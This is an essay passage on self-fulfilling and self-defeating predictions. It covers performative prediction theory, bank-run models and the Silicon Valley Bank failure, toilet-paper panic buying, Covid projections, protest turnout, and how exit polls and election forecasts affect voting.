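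The model trained on the old data has θ = 0.2 and predicts rates of 70% and 30%. Once the lender uses it, the real rates become 74% and 26%. Retraining on those moves the rates to 74.8% and 25.2%, and further rounds approach 75% and 25%, where the predictions match the outcomes. This is the stable model, with θ = 0.25 and an average squared error of 0.1875. The optimal model has θ = 1/3. It is overconfident, predicting 83.3% and 16.7% when the real rates under it are 76.7% and 23.3%. But its average squared error is lower, at about 0.183, because its exaggerated predictions make the outcomes less uncertain.

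Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, curving upwards by at least some minimum amount γ as θ changes. The loss's slope must not change too abruptly as the data change, with β as the limit. Finally, the sensitivity ε, which bounds how far the data shift for each unit of change in θ, must be below γ/β. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. For a single announced probability and the Brier score, γ and β are equal, so the response function must have a slope safely between −1 and 1. The bank-run function does not meet this condition near 60%.

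A stable model is also easier to recognise than an optimal one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that a lender can test for stability by retraining on its latest data and seeing whether the model changes. To test for optimality, it would have to know how every other possible model would perform on the data its own use would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never give a reason to change it. Likewise, the newspaper that always announces a 90% risk has no record of a month in which it announced 10%, so it has no evidence that most of the runs were avoidable.

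The basic framework also assumes that a model leads to the same data every time it is used. This is doubtful for banks, because depositors who have lived through one false alarm may ignore the next.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide a model's performative risk into its loss on the data that exist before anyone uses it and the change in that loss when its use replaces those data with new ones. The first can be lowered by *learning*, which is what people usually mean by good prediction, and the second by *steering*, which means moving outcomes to where the model predicts them better. An ordinary track record shows only the sum of the two.

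### Calibrated by mixing forecasts

In a 2025 paper, Perdomo returns to the question raised in 1928 and gives a stronger answer than those published in 1954. He proves that a forecaster who may choose between forecasts at random can always find calibrated ones efficiently, without knowing the response function and even if it is discontinuous. The forecasts can also be calibrated within many groups at once, for example among small banks and among large ones.

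One suitable algorithm, K29, bases each new forecast on the errors of earlier ones. It gives more weight to errors made on similar cases and at similar probabilities, and searches for a number at which the weighted overestimates and underestimates cancel out. If underestimates outweigh overestimates even at 100%, it outputs 100%, and if overestimates outweigh underestimates even at 0%, it outputs 0%. After n rounds, the forecaster has n slightly different forecasting rules and picks one at random for each new case. The bound on her calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so she needs about four times as many observations to halve it.

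Mixing two nearly equal forecasts can make the overall failure rate match the announced risk, despite the regulator's cut-off at 50%. Suppose the forecaster announces 50% for two thirds of the banks, chosen at random, and 50.001% for the rest. The regulator rescues only the second group. The first group has a 70% failure rate and the second 10%, so the overall rate is 2/3 × 70% + 1/3 × 10% = 50%. A scorer who rounds forecasts to the nearest per cent will find that banks given a 50% risk failed half of the time. But the forecasts were wrong by 20 percentage points for the first group and about 40 for the second. Perdomo's guarantee for such cases covers only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, and a scorer who separated 50% from 50.001% would find the error.

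Perdomo uses a milder jump to show how poor calibrated forecasts can be. The real probability is p + 0.01 if the announced p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No single number is correct, but a forecaster who announces 50% half the time and slightly more the other half is calibrated in the same sense as before. Her average squared error is about 0.25, as large as the variation in the outcomes, so her forecasts explain none of it. If she always announced 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time, so she would be slightly miscalibrated, but her error would be only 0.01. The calibrated forecasts have the worst performative risk available.

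This example is less damaging than it first looks. The cases have no features to tell them apart, so nobody could have predicted which events would happen, and the forecaster who always says 0% does well only by influencing the outcomes. Perdomo notes, however, that one could construct an example with the same response to forecasts in which the cases do differ. Strong and weak banks might then all get a forecast of about 50%, and half of each kind would fail, so the forecaster would be calibrated without having distinguished them.

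A scorer can catch a calibrated source that gives 50% for everything by checking whether it gives higher probabilities to the events that happen. A reflexive claim can defeat this test too. Suppose there are 200 identical banks whose depositors respond as in the bank-run example. The existing newspaper has announced a 60% risk of a run for every bank, and 60% have had runs. A rival tosses a coin for each bank and announces a 90% risk for heads and 10% for tails. If depositors believe him, about 90% of the "heads" banks and about 10% of the "tails" banks have runs. He is perfectly calibrated and seems to know which banks are weak, and his average Brier score is 0.09, compared with the newspaper's 0.24. If depositors had ignored him and 60% of each group had still had runs, he would have scored 0.41.

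## Rumours that a bank is failing

In the bank-run example, a forecast of high risk made a run likely, and a forecast of low risk kept depositors calm. The formula came from a thought experiment, but the behaviour it describes has a standard explanation. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) that depositors can bring down a sound bank without anyone making a mistake.

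### A bank with a hundred depositors

Suppose 100 people each deposit £100 with a bank, which invests the whole £10,000. The investments double in value if the bank holds them for two years, but if it sells them after one year it only gets its money back. Twenty depositors will need their money after one year, but nobody knows in advance which twenty. Everyone wants some protection against being one of them, so the bank promises £110 to anyone who withdraws after a year. Those who wait share whatever is left at the end of the second year.

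If only the 20 withdraw, the bank sells £2,200 of investments to pay them. The other £7,800 grows to £15,600, so each of the 80 people who waited gets £195, which is more than the £110 they could have withdrawn.

If everyone asks for their money after one year, the bank pays them in order of arrival. Its £10,000 covers 90 people in full, the next gets £100, and the last nine get nothing. Anyone who waits also gets nothing, because the bank has sold everything. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw should therefore join the queue.

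Both outcomes are *equilibria*, meaning that no depositor could do better by changing only her own decision. The model doesn't determine which will happen. Economists call a public event a *sunspot* if it moves depositors from one equilibrium to the other without changing the bank's finances, and a rumour can do this even if nobody believes it.

How many people have to withdraw before the rest should follow depends on how good the investments are. If n people withdraw after one year and each remaining pound grows to g pounds, then

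payout for waiting = g × (10,000 − 110n) / (100 − n)

Waiting is worthwhile as long as this is more than £110.

| Value of each £1 after two years | Payout for waiting if only 20 withdraw | Withdrawals needed to make leaving better |
|---|---|---|
| £2.00 | £195 | 82 |
| £1.20 | £117 | 46 |
| £1.10 | £107.25 | Any number |

If the bank has the best investments, it makes sense for a patient depositor, one who doesn't need their money, to withdraw only after 62 others like them have panicked and done so. With the middling investments, that number falls to 26. With the worst, all 80 patient depositors should withdraw even if they expect each other to keep their money in, so the bank will have a run with or without a rumour.

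Deposit insurance stops the panic by guaranteeing the money of those who wait. If depositors trust the guarantee, they have no reason to run, and the insurer has nothing to pay. A bank could also announce that it will stop paying after the 20th withdrawal, which would reassure the other depositors that their money was still invested. But that works only if the bank knows how many people really need their money, which a real bank can only guess.

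### Runs on banks that were already weak

Many economists doubt that runs often destroy healthy banks. Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason studied the Chicago banking panic of June 1932, the year in which Merton set his imaginary run. They found that the banks that failed had been weaker before the panic than those that survived.

Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner reached a similar conclusion from much more data in *Failing Banks* (2024), which covers American banks from 1863 to 2024. Failing banks typically had rising losses and relied increasingly on expensive funding, so simple figures from their published accounts predicted failure well. Runs were common before deposit insurance, but the banks that failed after them were mostly weak by the same measures. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York study of more than 3,000 historical runs, reported in July 2026, found that strong banks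 suffered runs too but usually survived.

One argument against blaming panics for bank failures is that liquidators recovered little money from the failed banks, which suggests that most were already insolvent. This evidence is imperfect because a forced sale lowers the price of a bank's assets, as it did for the bank that had to sell its loans at 80p in the pound.

A weak bank can also survive. The middle bank in the table is much weaker than the first, but it pays everybody if no more than 45 people withdraw. Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner modelled this in 2005. In their model, each depositor has slightly different information about the bank's prospects and worries about what the others have seen. A run happens when the prospects fall below a certain level, so runs hit weak banks, but some of those banks would have survived if depositors had stayed. The historical evidence fits this model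 about as well as it fits the view that runs only bring down banks that are already insolvent.

### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank used mainly by technology start-ups, failed in March 2023. It had bought long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose. According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on 8 March and tried to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more. Regulators closed it on 10 March.

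Boldrini and Carletti, in *Crisis Preparedness in the Era of Digital Banking*, put the first day's withdrawals at close to a quarter of the bank's deposits, in about eight hours. Depositors had good reason to hurry, since 94% of the deposits were uninsured. In the 2008 financial crisis, the worst outflows ranged from roughly 6% to 18% in a month.

The bank already knew of its weakness. Almost a year earlier, its own improved test of its cash position had projected a $35 billion shortfall over 30 days of stress, as PYMNTS's *New SVB Report Says Finance Risks Can’t Be Handled at Meetings Speed* reports.

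The run therefore followed a true announcement by a weak bank, which makes it a poor example of the false rumour Merton described. But spreading a true claim can also affect what happens. Depositors who read that the bank had lost $1.8 billion, and that others were leaving, had a reason to withdraw their money that they would not have had if the news had appeared only in a filing.

An account called Raging Capital Ventures gave an early warning on 18 January, in a series of tweets describing the bank's unrecognised losses and uninsured deposits. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) found that people shared the thread modestly at first and then ignored it until early March, when it got more than 1,000 retweets. The account had identified the problems seven weeks before the failure, before the warning reached a large audience. But in March the same tweets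 may have frightened depositors who had missed them in January.

Twitter users also revived a misleading video. A Bank of America customer had posted it from a branch in January, after a technical fault took money from many accounts. The bank fixed the fault by the next day, but people retweeted the video 66 times after 8 March, when it looked like evidence of a new run. Bank of America was never in serious danger.

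### Twitter and bank shares

Cookson and colleagues examined whether Twitter made the crisis worse for banks in general, using 5.4 million original tweets about listed American banks posted between January 2020 and 13 March 2023. They sorted the banks into thirds by how many tweets each received from 1 January to 15 February 2023, before there was much talk of runs. A count from the crisis itself would have been misleading, because people tweet more about a bank when its shares are already falling. The median bank in the top third had 344 tweets per 30 days, compared with 22.5 in the bottom third.

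Between 1 and 14 March, banks in the top third for earlier Twitter exposure lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value than other banks. Neither losses on assets nor uninsured deposits explained the difference.

Twitter exposure mattered most for banks with weak balance sheets. Cookson and colleagues measured weakness by multiplying the fall in the value of a bank's assets by the share of its deposits that was uninsured. Depositors have little to fear unless the bank has losses and their deposits are uninsured. Silicon Valley Bank's assets had lost about 12% of their value, which was close to the median, so its losses alone don't explain why it failed and most others didn't. Among banks that scored high on the combined measure, those with the most Twitter activity lost about 30% of their market value between 6 and 14 March, while those with little activity lost about 15%.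 Leaving out Silicon Valley Bank hardly changed this result.

Two further tests were about timing. During the crisis, if many tweets mentioned a bank over a four-hour period, its share price tended to fall in the next hour, especially if the bank was weak. Prices also fell between five minutes before a negative tweet and five minutes after it. This fall was roughly ten times as large if the tweet's author seemed to belong to the start-up world, or if the tweet used words associated with contagion.

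These results are about shareholders, but a run happens when depositors withdraw their money. A shareholder may read a worrying tweet and sell because he expects a run, even if no depositor has seen the tweet. Cookson and colleagues used share prices because they had no daily or hourly figures for withdrawals. They found that banks with high earlier exposure lost more uninsured deposits in the first quarter of 2023, but a quarterly total can't show whether the money left before or after the tweets.

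The tweets in January were also not spread across banks at random. A bank with many tweets may have had many customers in technology, who also exchange news by telephone and private message. The five banks with the most tweets about runs in March had already attracted unusually many tweets about cryptocurrency. Some of the 6.6 points may therefore reflect the kind of customers these banks had. The tests over a few minutes are a good answer to this objection for share prices, but not for withdrawals.

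### The Federal Reserve's second review

Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve, which had supervised it, suggested in a review that social media, a closely connected group of depositors and new technology might together have changed how runs work (Federal Reserve, 2023). Michelle Bowman, a member of the Fed's board, said in a speech that May that "traditional concerns" had started the run and that social media had "fueled" it (Federal Reserve, 2023).

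In September 2026 Bowman, by then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced a different conclusion. The consulting firm Charles River Associates had found that social media did not trigger the run, and no evidence that social media sped it up, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). The Tribune reports that 96% of the social media discussion of the run came after the bank's failure had become inevitable.

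That is good evidence against the popular story that a flood of public posts destroyed the bank, since posts can't cause a failure that is already inevitable. It is weaker evidence that the earlier 4% made no difference. The bank's ten largest depositors held $13.3 billion, by Boldrini and Carletti's figures, so a post with very few readers could matter a great deal. If an investor saw one and phoned the founders of 50 start-ups, a count of posts would not include the calls. The 4% figure also depends on when the failure became inevitable. If that was late on 9 March, it includes whatever people posted while depositors were withdrawing $40 billion.

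The new finding contradicts Cookson and colleagues less than it seems to. Their first draft, from April 2023, opened by stating flatly that social media "fueled a bank run" on Silicon Valley Bank, though they had only indirect evidence for this. In the June version, they still say that Twitter contributed to that run, but their main results compare many banks and hold when Silicon Valley Bank is excluded. Twitter may have had little to do with that bank's failure and still have made the following days worse for other banks.

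The review has also become politically disputed. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* says that Fed staff did the earlier review quickly and with a limited scope, and that an outside firm, Starling, would lead the new one. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to Starling's connections with Randal Quarles, a former vice chair for supervision. The new review found that no directive from him had caused the supervisors' delays. A letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) raised the question of whether the review was a waste of public money. But Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, said in American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* that an outside review was a good idea. He noted that the Fed's first review had not mentioned that the bank's chief executive sat on the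 board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank.

These arguments are mostly about the supervisors and give little reason to accept or reject the finding on social media. To judge that finding, readers would need to see how Charles River Associates chose the posts and dated the point of no return. The Fed had not released the full report when Bowman spoke. The initial findings mainly assess three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*.

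### Invented posts and automated withdrawals

Silicon Valley Bank had real losses, but someone who wants to start a run can invent them. In February 2025 Say No to Disinfo, a British research group, and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a survey in which about 500 people in the UK saw AI-generated posts suggesting that their bank was unsafe. About a third said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27% said somewhat likely. The two organisations estimated that £10 of advertising could move as much as £1 million.

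The survey shows that such posts can worry people, but it didn't measure withdrawals. It is easier to say you would move your money than to open another account or find one you trust more. Respondents were also asked to look at the posts, whereas most people scroll past most advertisements. In a real scare, they would also see the bank's denial, and many would remember that their deposits were insured.

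The money estimate multiplies these answers by average deposits and by the number of people an advertisement might reach, so it magnifies any exaggeration in them. If £10 paid for 2,000 views, each view would have to move an average of £500, counting views by people who ignored the post or used another bank. I would trust a few days of real withdrawal data more than any number of surveys like this one.

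The false message about Access Bank in July 2026 was a real-world test of such a rumour, but its effect was not measured well. Reports mention no run, and the bank's denial suggests that it was not facing a severe one on 30 July. It could still have lost some deposits. Finding out would require comparing its daily withdrawals with those of similar Nigerian banks.

That comparison should start in July, long before the supposed closure on 23 September, because a rumour with a distant date can cause an immediate run. People who believed the message had a reason to withdraw their money by 22 September. Anyone who expected a crowd that day had a reason to go on the 21st, and so on back to the day the message arrived.

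AI agents that can act for their users might one day make these withdrawals themselves. PYMNTS suggests that, with AI and instant cash management, companies could be held back by the need for someone with authority to act, rather than by a lack of information. A company that gave its agent that authority would remove a delay during which a treasurer might have phoned the bank.

The middle bank in the table shows why this could matter. It is safe if only the 20 people who need their money withdraw. Suppose 26 of the other depositors use agents that read the same false page and withdraw at once. That makes 46 withdrawals, so the remaining 54 depositors would do better to withdraw too, even if they all know the page is false. If the 26 had relied on different sources, perhaps only five of them would have withdrawn, and the bank would have survived.

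The main danger is that many agents may make the same mistake at once. Speed matters less, since Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $40 billion in a day without agents. Boldrini and Carletti also cite research from 2025 finding that online banking makes extreme outflows only modestly worse. Agents could even prevent runs by spreading a customer's savings among several banks in quiet times, so that insurance covered all the savings. These claims about agents are speculative until there is data on how they behave in a scare.

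### How much of a failure the rumour caused

Suppose rumours spread about 1,000 strong banks and 100 weak ones, raising each strong bank's chance of failure from 0.1% to 0.3% and each weak bank's from 50% to 70%. We would expect three strong banks and 70 weak ones to fail, compared with one strong bank and 50 weak ones without the rumours. The rumours caused 22 of the 73 failures, or 30%, and the other 51 would have happened anyway.

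A historian who examined the 73 failed banks would find that 70 of them had been weak. She might conclude that rumours don't matter, but 20 of the 22 failures that they caused were among those weak banks. If rumours never save a bank, the share of failures that they caused is

share caused by rumours = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₀ and p₁ are again the chances of failure without and with the rumour. For the weak banks this is 20/70, or about 29%. For the strong banks it is two thirds, but strong banks hardly ever fail.

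These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Cookson and colleagues' 6.6 percentage points can't be used to estimate them, because a fall in a bank's share price is not a change in its chance of failing. For Silicon Valley Bank, p₀ was probably high. The Tribune reports that the unrealised losses on its securities were larger than its capital, and almost all its depositors had reason to leave once they noticed. The bank would probably have failed that year even without Twitter. The spread of the news had more effect on the date, because the bank could fail within two days only if depositors acted at once, whether they heard by tweet or by telephone.

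## Shortage warnings and turnout predictions

In a bank run, every withdrawal gives the remaining depositors another reason to withdraw. Other actions become less attractive as more people take them. The wording of a claim often doesn't show which kind of action it will provoke. Suppose a local radio presenter announces that the hospital car park will be full by nine o'clock. The car park fills by half past eight if most listeners set off earlier, but it never fills if most take the bus.

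Economists call an action a *strategic complement* if a person gains more from it when she expects more people to take it, and a *strategic substitute* if she gains less. Setting off early is a complement, because the earlier other drivers arrive, the earlier you have to arrive to get a parking space. Driving is a substitute, because each extra car makes the bus more attractive. A prediction that many people will do something therefore tends to fulfil itself if the action is a complement and to defeat itself if it is a substitute. Palacio-Vera's trackers and hermits face these two situations.

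### How a shelf empties

Suppose 1,000 households use the same shop, and each buys one pack of toilet paper every four weeks. The shop normally sells 250 packs a week and starts this week with 300. Everybody hears a rumour of a shortage, but only 62 households believe it. About three quarters of those, or 46, had not planned to buy a pack this week and now buy one early. The shop sells 296 packs and has four left at the end of the week, so the believers alone don't empty the shelf.

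The other 938 households think the rumour is false, but they may still worry about what their neighbours will do. Buying early costs very little, since toilet paper doesn't spoil, while running out is unpleasant. If buying early costs c and running out costs L, a household that will run out unless it finds a pack in time should buy early when

chance of finding the shelf empty later > c / L

If a household would pay 20p to avoid the extra trip and £10 to avoid running out, a 2% chance of running out is enough to justify the trip. Suppose one in ten of the unbelieving households that had not planned to buy this week reasons like this. They want another 70 packs, which brings the total to 366. As a result, 66 households find an empty shelf, tell their friends and post photographs. People who dismissed the rumour on Monday now have good evidence that the shop is short of toilet paper, so the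 next delivery sells faster.

Nobody in this example uses more toilet paper than before. The early buyers have a spare pack and will buy less later, so the panic ends once people's cupboards are full. The prediction that the shop would run out by Saturday came true, even though the country was never running out of toilet paper.

The warning could also have prevented the shortage. If the shop's manager had read it on Monday and ordered another 100 packs, the shop would have had 400 packs for 366 buyers, and the warning would have turned out false. But shoppers can react within hours, while a delivery may take days, so warnings about this weekend tend to cause the shortages they predict. A warning about next year gives manufacturers time to produce more and shoppers little reason to hurry.

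### Toilet paper in Japan

Japan makes nearly all its toilet paper. In late February 2020, as Covid-19 spread, a rumour went round that the country's supply came from China and would soon run out, according to Tokyo Weekender. On 1 March a Twitter user posted that production was normal and stocks were available, and asked people not to hoard, but shops ran out anyway. The episode is a useful test of the effect of news, because people's expectations changed without any change in production.

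In a survey by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, only 6.2% of people said they had believed in the shortage, which is the share of believers in the example above. This suggests that many buyers were reacting to other buyers. Ritsumeikan University (2020) explained that false rumours often start from good intentions and concern matters that are important but ambiguous.

*Impact of correcting misinformation on social disruption* measured how far the rumour and its corrections spread on social media, and modelled the effect of each on excessive buying. It concluded that the corrections, like the rumour, can cause disruption. The 2021 preprint was titled *Corrective Information Does Not Necessarily Curb Social Disruption*. People who read "There is plenty of toilet paper, so please stop hoarding" learn that supply is adequate, but also that other people are hoarding, so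 even those who believe the whole message may sensibly go to the shop.

The size of this effect is uncertain. People post corrections because they have seen empty shelves, so corrections and heavy buying would rise together even if the corrections had no influence. Television also showed the queues, and people who saw them there might have gone shopping without reading any tweets. The study does show that more correction isn't automatically better. To find out how much buying the corrections caused, researchers would need to compare towns that received them with towns that didn't.

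In Australia, a false claim that face masks and toilet paper came from the same raw material set off similar hoarding. Lee reported in *Panic Buying of Toilet Paper Amid Fake News Spread in Australia* that the hoarding continued after the authorities called the claim baseless, and that supermarkets limited how much each customer could buy. A limit of one pack stops a frightened household from taking five and gives others less reason to fear that the shelf will be empty tomorrow. It would not have kept the shop in the example from running out, because nobody there bought more than one pack.

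Japan had another toilet paper scare in 2026. *Lessons from Japan's SNS-Driven Panic Buying Scare* (Seo, 2026) traces it to a photograph from the 1973 oil crisis, in which about a dozen people reach for rolls in a crowded supermarket aisle. The picture was genuine but contained no information about supplies in 2026. It could still start a rush because each person who saw it knew that many others had seen it too.

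### Warnings that lead to prevention

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the epidemic. A week later the government ordered people to stay at home. Roughly 50,000 people died in the first wave.

The projection saved the other 460,000 only if nobody would have taken precautions without it. Ministers and the public could already see overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy, and many people were staying at home before the order. Ferguson and his colleagues thought that some people would probably react. Without their projection, the government might have given the same order a few days later.

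Issuing the order a few days earlier could have prevented many deaths. If infections double every four days, they multiply by 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, in a week and by about 1.2 in a day. If deaths in the first wave were proportional to infections on the day of the order, a projection that brought the order forward by a week cut those deaths by about 70%, and one that brought it forward by a day cut them by about 16%. The evidence that staying at home reduced infections is fairly strong, but nobody knows how much earlier the order came because of the projection, or whether it came earlier at all.

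The evidence is weaker for the Year 2000 problem. In the 1990s engineers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail when 1999 became 2000. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and few serious failures followed. Sceptics note that countries that spent much less also had few failures. Defenders of the warning reply that those countries relied less on computers and used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. Both arguments are reasonable, so the warning may have prevented many serious failures or few. The repairs are easier to assess, since engineers could set a computer's clock forward and see whether it failed.

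### A march in Hong Kong

It isn't clear whether people are more or less likely to march when they expect many others to. A large crowd may protect its members and is more likely to win concessions, so people may want to join it. But someone who hears that half a million others are going may decide she isn't needed.

Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested this with students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology before the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. A week before the march, they asked students whether they planned to go and what share of the other participants planned to go. Students earned a small bonus for a guess within two percentage points of the true share. The average guess was 15.8%, close to the true figure of 17%, but individual guesses varied widely.

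On the day before the march, the researchers gave the true figure to a random two thirds of the students. Those who had guessed too low learnt that the march was more popular than they thought, and those who had guessed too high learnt the opposite. Two weeks after the march, 1,234 students reported whether they had gone. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of marchers:

| Student's earlier guess | Did not receive the figure | Received the figure |
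|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students were less likely to march if they learnt that more of their classmates planned to, and more likely if they learnt that fewer did. Their classmates' marching was a substitute for their own. Averaging the two groups would have hidden this because the effects have opposite signs.

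Only 37 students marched, so a few different decisions would have changed the percentages a good deal. The result is only weakly significant for students who had guessed too low, but firmer for those who had guessed too high. Cantoni and colleagues got similar answers when they compared the second result with 10,000 random reassignments of the students. They also had to rely on students' own reports of whether they had marched. To see whether students would hide risky opinions, they asked some political questions both directly and by a method that conceals individual answers. Support for Hong Kong's independence was about the same either way, although students understated their support for violence when asked directly. Students who would admit to wanting independence would probably also admit to attending a peaceful march.

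A common problem with such experiments would have pushed the result the other way. Students might have taken a high figure as a hint that the researchers approved of marching, or as a sign that the cause was good. Either would have made them more likely to go.

The figures also allow a rough calculation of what a correct public forecast would have been. Receiving the true number moved students' expectations of their classmates' turnout by 5.9 percentage points on average, and their own turnout by 2.7 points in the opposite direction. Each extra ten points of expected turnout therefore cut actual turnout by about 4.6 points. On average, the students expected 14.5% of their classmates to march, and 3% did. If the response is a straight line and everyone believes the forecast, a forecast of 6.6% would have been right, because it would have lowered expectations by 7.9 points and raised turnout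 by 3.6, from 3% to 6.6%. A public forecast of 3%, the actual turnout, would have been wrong because it would have raised turnout above 3%.

Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons why students were less likely to march when they expected a larger turnout. The students thought a larger march was more likely to succeed, but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. People who stay at home also benefit if a march succeeds. Going to a small march may also show more commitment than going to a large one. The researchers don't expect the same result everywhere. Hong Kong's march was an annual event in a city that then protected the right to protest, so anyone who missed it could go the next year. Safety in numbers may matter more in a single uprising that will either bring down a dictator or be defeated.

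Research in other countries points towards complements. Cantoni and colleagues describe a study by González, which found that students in Chile were more likely to protest if their peers did. Other researchers found that an online social network increased protests in Russia and that mobile phones increased them in Africa. None of these studies separates the effect of expecting a large crowd from the effects of learning when and where to meet or hearing why the cause is good. They show that contact between protesters increases turnout, which is compatible with the Hong Kong result. A friend's message about when to meet could bring someone to a march even if news of the expected crowd would have kept her at home.

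### Voting after the result is known

In his 1954 paper, Simon considered two ways voters might react to an election forecast. In the *bandwagon effect*, voters tend to favour the predicted winner, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. In the *underdog effect*, they tend to favour the predicted loser, which makes it less likely to come true.

Voters can also react by staying at home. In a standard model from political science, a person votes if

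P × B + D > C

where P is her chance of casting the deciding vote, B is what she gains if her side wins, D is the satisfaction of doing her duty, and C is the trouble of going to vote. A forecast of a clear win lowers P for supporters of both candidates. If duty alone gets people to the polling station, it makes no difference.

A French electoral reform provided a good test. Before 2005, many voters in France's western overseas territories, such as Martinique and French Polynesia, voted after television had announced the mainland result. These announcements, based on exit polls and early counts, were usually accurate to within a percentage point. The western territories have only about 1.5% of the electorate, so their votes could almost never change who won. The reform moved their voting to Saturday, the day before the mainland votes.

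Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, compared the western territories with the eastern ones, where people voted without knowing the mainland result both before and after the reform. Between the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, average turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the west and from 55% to 64% in the east, so it rose about ten percentage points more in the west. Their main estimate is that knowing the result cut turnout by about 11 points.

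The effect is large, but there were only five western territories, and something else might have changed turnout there between 2002 and 2007. Morton and colleagues therefore made the same comparison for parliamentary elections, in which each territory chooses its own representatives, so the mainland result can't settle the local contest. They found no significant change. Their estimates for presidential elections range from 6 to 18 points depending on the method, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

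*Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* supports the same conclusion, though the effect was smaller. French media may not publish exit polls while people are still voting, but Belgian and Swiss media do, and many French people visit their websites. In the second round of the 2017 presidential election, turnout fell by 3 to 4 percentage points after the foreign reports appeared. A smaller effect makes sense because these voters had seen early estimates at most, while the overseas voters knew the final result.

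An exit poll can also raise turnout. During one Danish referendum, an exit poll suggested that the proposal would fail. Turnout then rose in the last hours of voting, and the proposal passed. Some observers concluded that the poll had alarmed supporters into voting, but more people may simply have voted after work. If the observers were right, the prediction of failure defeated itself because supporters saw that their votes were needed.

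Morton and colleagues also found signs of a bandwagon effect. Before the reform, a larger lead on the mainland went with a larger lead for the same candidate in the western territories. Afterwards the relationship reversed, which could mean that voters had stopped copying the mainland. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on turnout, because it comes from 60 observations and the period after the reform contains only two elections with two rounds each. In that period, each extra point of lead on the mainland went with a lead about four points smaller in the west. It is hard to think of a reaction to exit polls that would produce this, so the popularity of particular candidates in the territories probably explains much of it.

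### Forecasts of a likely win

Forecasts of a candidate's chances are available for months before an election, while exit polls come late on election day. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) studied how Americans understand these forecasts by describing an invented Senate race to 4,151 people. Some read that their preferred candidate was expected to win 55% of the vote, others that she had an 87% chance of winning, and a third group saw both figures. Given typical polling errors, the two figures described the same race.

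People who saw only the vote share expected her to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while those who saw only the probability expected 64.6%. Some apparently confused the two numbers, since 8.6% of the people who saw only a probability gave almost exactly that number when asked for the vote share.

To see whether this affects behaviour, Westwood and colleagues ran a voting game with 1,171 people. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Voting cost $1. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost, so a deciding vote was worth $4. A player who cared only about money should therefore have voted only if she thought her chance of deciding the result was above 25%. Before players decided whether to vote, the researchers showed them a randomly chosen vote share and probability of winning.

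A probability 20 points away from 50% cut voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one 40 points away cut it by 6.9. The vote shares had no detectable effect, but they ranged only from 40% to 60%, so the experiment was poorly suited to detecting one. The estimated effects per point were similar, at 0.13 for vote shares and 0.17 for probabilities, but a few points of vote share correspond to many points of probability. By these estimates, a 55% vote share would cut voting by about 0.7 points, and an 87% chance of winning would cut it by about 6.3.

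The study drew criticism before it appeared in a journal. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who studies elections, describes the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). The forecaster Nate Silver said that people in the survey were underconfident, which contradicted the study's main idea. Gelman couldn't find the basis for this, but the published paper contains it. People who read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning put her chance at about 70%. They thought her victory less likely than the forecast implied, but expected her to win by a wider margin. Turnout could fall if people decide whether to vote based on the margin they expect, but the survey doesn't show that they do.

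Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, objected that nobody had found a significant effect on people's intention to vote. In his own four studies, with 854 people in total, any effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Westwood's side replied that 93% of people in their survey said they would vote whatever they read, which left little room for a difference, and that the game made voting cost something. Both points are fair, but a dollar in a game is a poor substitute for an election, in which people also vote out of duty and campaigners knock on their doors. Gelman concluded that he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election.

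If forecasts reduce turnout, which side they help depends on who reads them. Suppose 510,000 supporters of candidate A and 490,000 of candidate B would vote if nobody published a forecast. A website then gives A an 85% chance of winning, and 6% of the people who read this stay home, which is about what we would expect from the game. If everyone reads it, A wins by 479,400 votes to 460,600. If only A's supporters read it, A loses by 479,400 to 490,000. The forecast lowers the chances of whichever candidate's supporters read it more.

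Westwood and colleagues think this might have mattered in 2016, when forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning. The websites that published such forecasts had mostly left-leaning audiences. Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 percentage points and Wisconsin by 0.8, so an effect much smaller than the one in the game could have changed the result in those states. But nobody knows how many of her supporters stayed home because of a forecast, or how many others gave money and volunteered because a forecast in their state looked close.

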